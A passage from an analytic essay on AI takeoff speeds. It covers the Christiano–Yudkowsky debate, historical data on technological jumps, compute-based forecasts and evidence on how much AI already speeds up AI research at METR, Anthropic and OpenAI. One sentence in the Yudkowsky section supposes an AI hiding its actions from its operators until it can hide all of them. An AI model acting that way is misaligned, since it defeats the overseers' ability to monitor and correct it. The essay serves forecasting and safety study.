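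The last condition, that spending buys capability, looks the weakest. New researchers can take years to become useful at the frontier, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some duplicate each other's efforts and some work can't be done in parallel. It is also easier to buy chips than ideas. If automating research mostly requires scaling up today's systems, heavy spending should first produce a series of expensive, partly useful systems. If it requires a single missing idea, there will still be a sudden jump when someone finds it, even if a thousand well-paid people are looking.

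### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. He later debated this argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth.

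He also applies the argument to investors. If somebody can raise a certain sum to train a system able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. The earlier project would therefore already have attracted the money and attention that the later one would need.

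In the exchange, Christiano expects growth to speed up considerably, but without a sudden jump, around the time AI systems catch up with people at some kind of work. Total output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and AI's output is growing faster. If people's output stays at 100 while AI's doubles every year, from 25 to 50, 100, 200 and 400, the total goes from 125 to 150, 200, 300 and 500. Annual growth then rises from 20% to 33%, 50% and 67%. For research on AI itself, he imagined a system that doubles the speed of the whole field, then perhaps another doubling six months later and another three months after that.

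He thinks that just before a process is fully automated, people will be improving its output only modestly, so removing them won't suddenly lift a sharp bottleneck and produce the late jump that Amdahl's law allows. He doesn't give an example, but a laboratory could have AI do 99% of the work a hundred times faster while people do the last 1%, judging results, at their old pace. Its overall speed-up would be about 50. Letting AI judge the results too would raise the raw speed-up to 100, but AI's poor judgement would waste some of the work. If 70% of the work is spoiled, the useful speed-up is 30, and the laboratory does better to keep its human judges. When the share spoiled falls to half, the two arrangements are equally good, and the laboratory can switch to AI judges. The useful speed-up doesn't jump at the switch, and it then rises from 50 towards 100 as AI's judgement improves.

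The example depends on bad judgement spoiling only part of the work. If one wrong decision could ruin everything, as it might in a very large training run, the laboratory would keep its human judges until AI was about as good as they were. Output would then jump when AI replaced them.

Christiano allowed for another exception in the exchange. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. A laboratory that kept its best agents away from its own code for safety or legal reasons would build up unused capability in this way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, so he was defending the outcome he thought more likely.

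### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system nearly always exists, but denies that it has nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced almost nothing. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none of them flew 80% slower than the *Flyer*. Before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling 10% as many transactions a year. He also doubts that large investments would come before the breakthrough, because the slightly worse system's results may not be exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million on a larger version.

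That last objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Christiano estimated that year that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and companies now spend far more. He also predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and get better through many small improvements, greatly speeding up coding before anything drastic happened. The steady growth of METR's time horizons fits that prediction, though they measure performance on single tasks, not how fast a laboratory's work progresses.

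Some of Yudkowsky's thresholds depend on an AI system's surroundings rather than on the system itself. An AI system that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide all of them. A vaccine designed in an hour instead of a day reaches patients no sooner if regulators take months to approve it. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until the world suddenly ends. But regulatory delay matters less inside a laboratory, which needs nobody's approval to let an agent rewrite its training code. Crossing a payoff threshold could therefore be gradual in AI research even if it is sudden in the wider economy.

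Christiano had also written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases others. The multiplication factor is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. At a factor of 0.999, a single neutron sets off a chain that involves about 1,000 neutrons in total and then dies out. At 1.001, the reaction grows, and after 10,000 generations there are about 22,000 neutrons for each one at the start. Almost none would be left at 0.999, so a 0.2% increase in the multiplication factor makes the number of neutrons several hundred million times larger.

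The arithmetic is right, but how suddenly things change after crossing such a threshold depends on how long a generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons in a reactor doubles in about 700 generations, which pass quickly because each lasts a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI systems takes six months to build and each one multiplies the rate of improvement by 1.001, that rate takes about 350 years to double. At that pace, a laboratory that had only just crossed the threshold would hardly notice a change, so a sudden takeoff would require a factor well above one or very short generations.

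### Chimpanzees and the missing piece

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes that evolution had not made could make them much better at both. He expects AI developers to find such improvements early because they do select for usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that some designs must still gain a great deal from a small alteration if a few of evolution's small genetic changes added so many abilities at once.

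Both points seem right, but they address different questions. Yudkowsky's makes it credible that a small design change can unlock many abilities together. Christiano's gives a reason to think that people who want those abilities will find partial versions first. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded that the evolutionary comparison should not count for much. He also noted that the intermediate species would offer little comfort. The seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern people are about 1.4% of the history of animal life since the Cambrian period, and the same share of the history of AI is roughly one year. He calls this comparison of timescales forced, but it shows that gradual progress can still be too fast to react to.

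Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer is "Probably." They point out that human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger. Nobody knows what change in our ancestors made the difference, so nobody can tell how close AI systems are to a similar change. They suggest that poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning might be holding AI back. Once one laboratory found the missing piece, its system might "separate from the pack", as humanity did from other animals.

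By the supplement's figures, one of them unofficial, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years, which is five successive quadruplings. Each new model was more useful than the last, but size alone has not put any laboratory permanently ahead so far. Memory and continual learning are more interesting candidates for a threshold, because a weakness in either could spoil an agent's work on a long research project however good its other skills were. But both are well-known shortcomings, so AI Impacts' argument applies best here. Several rich companies want to fix them, and each will release a partial fix if it can. A full fix would put one laboratory far ahead only if partial fixes were nearly worthless. The supplement gives no evidence on that point, and it says its main argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds.

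### How often technology has jumped

Either side can pick examples that suit it, like Bitcoin or the chimpanzee. AI Impacts tried to do better by collecting historical data. Its researchers gathered possible cases of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each case, they chose measures they could find records for. They ended up with 38 trends, in areas from ship size to syphilis deaths.

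They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of a century or more. Many came from trends so short or noisy that almost any new record would have looked like a jump, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of its trend. Ten events passed that test and represented at least a century of progress.

| Event | What jumped | Circumstances |
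|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | It stood 62.5 metres tall, when the previous record was about 13 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | It never filled its holds and lost money for years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | It worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | It came eight years later, mostly for lack of support |
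| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | It shot 25 miles high but could hit only city-sized targets |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Aeroplanes at last had enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Its designers used a new theory of bridges |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | They drew on new physics and a vast programme |
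| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | Only a very fast missile can travel that far |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | It belonged to a newly discovered class of materials |

Two of the ten work just as a payoff threshold should. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. Crossing the Atlantic at that speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster as they gained range, and the first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Sixteen years of gradual improvement therefore appeared in the record for crossing speed as a single jump.

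The missile's jump was even harder to avoid. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. To cross the Atlantic, it must travel at about 7,000 knots, many times faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump years ahead. Rivalry did not prevent the jump in speed in either case. Several teams were competing for a newspaper's cash prize when Alcock and Brown made the 1919 flight. But the flight's jump in value was much smaller. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber with no paying passengers, and regular passenger services by aeroplane did not start until 1939.

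That pattern runs through the collection. Grace sorted the measures by how closely they tracked what people wanted. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other trends averaged 0.7. A large jump in a feature doesn't always make a product more worthwhile, since a ship five times heavier than any before it can still be a bad investment. This roughly fits AI Impacts' argument about guns, although Grace leaves open whether trends are smoother when people put more effort into them.

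The collection gives only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and clear jump, but the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain them. Four of the ten events came from three closely related trends, all about the speed of crossing the Atlantic. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those, or 8% of the technologies, would count as large and clear on a closer look. The collection may also have missed some jumps, because AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history. Only two of the trends concern AI, one in chess and one in image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years.

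On average, each trend had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years, so a jump in any one measure is unlikely in a given decade. But people now track AI with hundreds of benchmarks, and at that rate a hundred independent measures would produce about one such jump every ten years. A jump in one of them would therefore not be strong evidence of a payoff threshold in research.

Grace also found, less reassuringly, that 15 of the trends changed their growth rate sharply at some point, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump often starts a period of faster growth, which would help whoever made the jump keep moving ahead.

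### Fast progress without a jump

Progress can also be smooth and still very fast. Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates the time between AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily take over all of them. "Readily" means that the necessary changes would be profitable for organisations, and that they could make them within a year if they tried. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone doing those tasks. Companies need not have adopted the AI for it to meet this definition.

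Davidson measures the distance between 20% automation and full automation in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms need half the computing power for the same result, effective compute doubles. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

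Three things increase effective compute: better algorithms, cheaper computing and more money for the largest training run. Without any help from AI, he expects effective compute to grow about threefold a year on average, which would cover a factor of 10,000 in eight years. A more careful model of human investment raises this to 12 years. When he lets partly automated research speed up further research, the time falls to about five years. Running the model many times with different assumptions lowers the median to about three years, partly because some runs assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

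He then adjusted the results by eye for things that the model leaves out, such as sudden breakthroughs and delays in putting new systems to use. His own estimates, in years, were these:

| Chance of taking no longer than this | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks in the economy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Research on AI software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

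Davidson expects the transition to take longer for research than for the whole economy because it starts sooner, while progress is still slow. AI would automate research earlier, so by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress would be quicker. The bottom row is the relevant one for a payoff threshold in AI research, and there a transition of less than a year has only about a 10% chance.

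In an accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives about a 15% chance that the economy-wide transition takes less than a year even if there are no sudden advances. The transition might require only a small increase in compute. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger, trained on three times as much data, needs only about ten times as much compute. Progress might also be very quick, because companies could suddenly devote a much larger share of the world's chips to one training run. He thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold. At a hundredfold a year, a tenfold increase takes six months and a 10,000-fold increase takes two years. At fivefold a year, they take about 17 months and almost six years.

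Partial automation adds to this speed even if there is no threshold. Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Both figures slightly exceed what Amdahl's law would allow even if AI did its share instantly, so he is assuming that abundant AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour.

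The model assumes that capability rises continuously with research effort, so its results can't count as evidence against a jump. It also leaves out data as an input. Davidson described his probabilities as "massively in flux", and they depend heavily on how hard he thought full automation would be. His median guess was that training a system capable of it with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. With a median of 10³¹, he would have put the chance of an economy-wide transition in under a year at about 40% instead of 25%.

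A faster transition would make a short lead matter more. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10,000 in five years, a laboratory three months ahead of its nearest rival would have about 1.6 times its rival's effective compute. If the same growth took one year, the leading laboratory would have ten times as much. Neither laboratory would need to cross a threshold for this gap to appear.

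## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

If AI's usefulness rises smoothly, as Christiano expects, AI should already be adding a noticeable and growing amount to research, but if most of the gain comes only after a threshold, as Yudkowsky expects, it may have added little so far. Experiments, surveys and the laboratories' own accounts now provide a good deal of evidence, though much of it measures something other than research output.

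Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which the team spends writing code. An AI system takes over all the coding and finishes it in 10 days. The AI share of the code has risen from zero to 100% and coding is twice as fast, but the whole project takes 90 days instead of 100, so research output per year rises by only 11%.

### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials are the most reliable evidence, because they assign AI use by chance. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 software engineers at Google. It estimates that AI features shortened one complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Other studies followed people through their normal work and counted lines of code or finished code changes, which rose by 14% to 51%. These counts can overstate the speedup, because AI can write longer code that does the same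 thing and people can split the same work into more pieces.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by fixing the tasks in advance and timing each one. They recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The developers supplied 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

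Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer than others. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect.

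The researchers also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they kept. The slowdown was worse on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time.

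These developers kept using AI while it slowed them down, contrary to the delegation example's assumption that people would stop. In the labelled recordings, they used it on about five in six of the tasks where they could. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that a system has passed the break-even point.

When agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on some of the same projects, they could often write the core of a solution, but they left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A modest gain in thoroughness could turn many of these drafts into finished work, so the agents' usefulness may rise suddenly after a period of partial successes.

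METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. Taken at face value, the returning developers' change from 19% more time in the first experiment to 18% less in the second means that AI-assisted work became about 45% faster relative to work by hand, in well under a year.

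METR doubts that the numbers are accurate. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people more selective. Some developers ran several agents at once while doing something else, so nobody could tell exactly how long a task had taken.

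METR's estimate of the time AI saves could depend heavily on which tasks developers submit. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the short tasks, METR measures a saving of 5%. Over all ten, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. But she might never have done the long tasks without AI, because they weren't worth 20 hours each. In that case 66% is too high, and measuring time alone can't give the right figure.

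METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers in early 2026 were getting more from AI than a year earlier, but it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the speed-up at between 5% and 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. Under assumptions chosen to favour a high answer, the estimate is 20%. The trials therefore suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to modestly speeding them up on single tasks, but its effect on the people who rely on it most is very uncertain.

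### What technical workers report

If people won't work without AI, researchers can still ask them how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately how AI changed their speed and the value of their work, which can differ greatly. A researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her days by hand, but if her project hardly needed one, the value of her work has barely changed.

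The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how METR worded the question. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them.

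METR also asked about other dates, using the same wording for each. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents therefore expected the rise to slow, from about 54% in the first year to 25% in the second. But all three numbers are opinions that people gave in the same sitting. The remembered gain of 1.3 times for early 2025 also covers months in which METR timed developers and found that AI slowed them down. Those developers were doing different work from most of the survey's respondents, so both results could be right, but it isn't safe to assume that they are.

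There are other reasons to suspect exaggeration. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR still thinks averages this high are plausible.

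### Anthropic's figures

Neither the trials nor the survey measures work inside a leading AI company, where a payoff threshold would matter most. Anthropic has published more numbers about this than anyone else. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared software, at over 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Press accounts of that publication give different figures. The Next Web's article is titled *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's is titled *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Adoption elsewhere is lower. Google put the AI share of its new code at 50%, and The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 4.5% of public code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing software.

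The share of code that Claude writes measures how much engineers use it. That share could reach 80% without any increase in output if engineers wrote less code themselves. But Anthropic also says that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, nearly all her own, and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, she still writes 160 herself, more than before. If it writes 90%, she writes only 80. The two press figures therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether engineers write more code by hand than they used to.

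An eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress. In METR's first trial, developers with access to AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work but took longer to finish their tasks. People also have to review the extra code. The Next Web and The Decoder both report that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

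Anthropic's staff put their own gain from AI at about fourfold in a poll for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks published in April 2026. METR notes that the poll covered 130 people on Slack, and suspects that such respondents think about how long their present tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's own survey, the median gain in speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median gains in value. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed would mean a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value. Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to estimate whether AI progress can sustain itself, but also consider it very likely too high.

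Even if AI really made each person four times as fast, the laboratory's progress would not be four times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if half the time a research result takes is staff work and the rest is waiting for experiments, a fourfold gain in staff speed makes the whole process 1.6 times as fast. Progress doubles only if staff work is at least two-thirds of the total. That may be why Anthropic can report fourfold gains among its staff and still find no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. That finding is the company's most direct statement about output, and it counts against the idea that a threshold has already been crossed unnoticed. But progress could have become 30% or 60% faster without doubling.

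Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This rise matters because many people expect good judgement to be the last part of research to be automated. But it is a moderate improvement on single decisions, and it does not show what would happen if Claude chose the whole research programme.

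The sharpest rise appears in a September 2026 post in which Anthropic rated its own AI research and development. Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it carried the work forward while people supervised it. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, so a change in how generously a model rates could have affected the result.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may look like a step partly because the measure counts only work above a cut-off, like the all-or-nothing scoring behind many emergent abilities. Suppose every piece of work were scored by how independently Claude does it, and the scores formed a bell curve that moved up by the same amount each month. If 1% of the work lay above the cut-off at the start, the share in the following months could be about 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26%. Steady improvement is therefore enough to produce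 Anthropic's figures. The average score would be a better guide to whether Claude's independence had jumped.

### OpenAI's figures

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it announced that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, which means running models that write code for its own staff, had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI didn't say what the share was, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. It might have grown from 0.01% to 1%, still a small part of its research compute, or from 0.5% to 50%, a major change in how the company uses that compute.

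This figure probably comes closest to a jump in the record. Chips are scarce, and a chip running a coding agent can't be used for an experiment, so a laboratory would be unlikely to devote this much compute to agents unless it expected to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But compute is an input, and its use shows only that laboratories expect a benefit. The developers in METR's study also expected to benefit from AI and were wrong.

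On 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include choosing the research question, and people still set the company's research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements.

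According to the technology outlet Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention. Because this figure covers only successful tasks, the share of all such tasks that agents finished by themselves must be below half, whatever their success rate. For example, if agents hypothetically succeeded at 70% of the tasks and half of those successes needed help, they would have finished 35% by themselves. These agents may well save time, but they still need researchers' time at unpredictable moments.

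OpenAI also charts its models' performance on real research tasks. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads that chart as flat. If he is right, the use of coding agents grew hugely without a matching improvement on the tasks closest to research. Scores can stay flat while models improve if partial solutions get no credit, so it would help to know how close the failed attempts came to succeeding.

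### Agents that attempt the research themselves

Tests of agents working alone have similarly mixed results. Anthropic describes a test in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues find that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, but do poorly at complex debugging. Both kinds of work are common in a laboratory, and excellent optimisation does not make up for unreliable debugging.

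*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on research that lacks the clear success criteria of reproducing a result or speeding up a program. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. They did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result.

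The experiment covered only two cases, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. But it comes closer to measuring research output than anything else here, because qualified people judged whether the work was worth having. Its result also fits the idea that engineering has advanced faster than the rest of research. Execution can still fail, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

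### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 about what they expected. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI tools first make researchers faster, then take over parts of a project while people choose the direction, and finally run the whole research cycle. One laboratory researcher expected the early tools to make his coding five times as fast, not far above what Anthropic's staff claimed in spring 2026.

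They disagreed about whether the path is continuous. Those at leading laboratories mostly thought the path was clear and would need only incremental improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Laboratory staff said they had seen earlier objections fail first-hand. Sceptics pointed out that companies seeking investment have reasons to exaggerate.

One laboratory researcher described something very like a payoff threshold. He thought a model must be able to judge its own answers before it can improve without people, and that once it can, "human time" will stop limiting progress. Another expected no such threshold and thought AI's effect would resemble a gradual increase in the number of workers. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and usually expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good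 ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce many ideas. That makes judgement the most likely place for a late threshold, and the rejected papers in the Kirgis experiment are consistent with this.

Several participants proposed signs to watch for, including an AI system that multiplies researchers' output tenfold, or a time horizon of 40 hours. One said reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. By Anthropic's account, METR has since found that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is less than one and a half doublings short of 40. Nobody has credibly reported a tenfold increase in output, and measured productivity has moved much less towards that mark than the time horizon has towards 40 hours.

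The interviews have limits. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, many of them came through professional contacts, and they spoke before the surge in agent use in 2026. About half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected laboratories to keep their best research systems for internal use. If that happens, studies of outside programmers will become steadily less informative about the laboratories.

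### Better measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures that companies, governments or outside researchers could track. Some concern how well people can oversee automated research. Others could help to locate a payoff threshold:

- **Team comparisons.** Experimenters would give the same research tasks to people, to AI systems and to mixed teams. If AI systems alone began to match the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding much.
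- **Researchers' time.** Software would record how long staff spend on coding, checking and other activities. A laboratory could then see which work had become the bottleneck.
- **Uses of compute.** Companies would report how they divide their chips among research activities, which would supply the level missing from OpenAI's hundredfold figure.
- **Staff numbers and spending.** A shrinking research staff, or a rising share of the budget going to compute, could be a sign that AI is replacing labour.
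- **Compute efficiency.** This is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score, and it measures the results of research directly.

Each measure can mislead when used alone. A laboratory that spends $40 million on staff and $60 million on compute has a compute share of 60%. If it triples its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to 82% even though it hasn't automated any work. Staff numbers can also grow while AI takes over much of the work, if the company is expanding quickly. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several measures together. They also warn that existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so better scores indicate that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is.

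*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such measures lag behind the automation they track, and that Chan and colleagues give no clear value at which automation becomes excessive. The lag is a particular problem when looking for a threshold, because a laboratory might notice lower hiring or better compute efficiency only months after its agents had become much more useful, and outsiders would learn of it even later.

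### Has use jumped, and has output?

| Series | What it measures | Change | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trials | Speed on single tasks | From 19% more time with AI to between 4% and 18% less | Uncertain climb |
| METR survey | Self-reported value of work | From 1.3 to 2 times in a year | Climb, from memory |
| Anthropic's merged code | Use | From low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months | Very steep rise |
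| Work that Claude leads | Use | From under 1% to 26% in six months | Step, or a steady rise past a cut-off |
| OpenAI's coding inference | Use | Hundredfold growth in share in six months | Probable step |
| Claude's research decisions | Quality of single decisions | From 50% to 64% better than people's | Moderate climb |
| OpenAI's research tasks, as Naam reads them | Performance on research tasks | Little or none | Flat |
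| Anthropic's overall progress | Research output | No sustained doubling attributable to AI | No large step |

Use of AI agents for research has very probably jumped, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of the jump is harder to estimate. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier trend, and these companies hardly used agents for research before 2025. The evidence for a jump in output is much weaker. People finish single tasks modestly faster and report that their work is worth up to twice as much, but none of the output measures shows a sudden jump.

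A recent acceleration could still be missing from the data. The natural place to look is compute efficiency, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. New research ideas also take time to improve models. If OpenAI's agents began producing useful ideas in spring 2026, the company would have had to test those ideas at small scale and train a new model before outsiders could notice a difference.

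The pattern so far fits Christiano's expectation of gradual gains, but it does not rule out the late jump that Amdahl's law allows. At Anthropic, the bottleneck is now human review. If AI can take over enough of the reviewing without letting serious mistakes through, the coding agents' unused capacity could become useful quite quickly. If output rises only a little after that, because experiments or research judgement become the next bottleneck, the case for a sharp threshold will be much weaker.

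## When would automated research keep speeding itself up?

If AI took over the reviewing that now holds up Anthropic's engineers, the company might do research twice as fast. That would be a one-off gain, like the one North got in the invented case by reaching 100. The fourth link of the argument holds only if the faster research produces AI systems that speed research up again, enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

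Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the difference with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI system, which does all the research and writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems, which together write two papers a month. Later doublings need more papers, because the easy discoveries come first. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers and takes three months, and the third needs 18 and takes four and a half months. Progress slows down even though AI does all the research and its workforce keeps doubling.

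If each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. In the model, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That is impossible in reality, so something outside the model would have to stop them. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, every doubling takes two months.

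Full automation is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate, contrary to what Good expected, and it isn't necessary either. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. A laboratory could achieve this with people still doing a tenth of the work, if each improvement in its AI systems raised the whole team's output enough.

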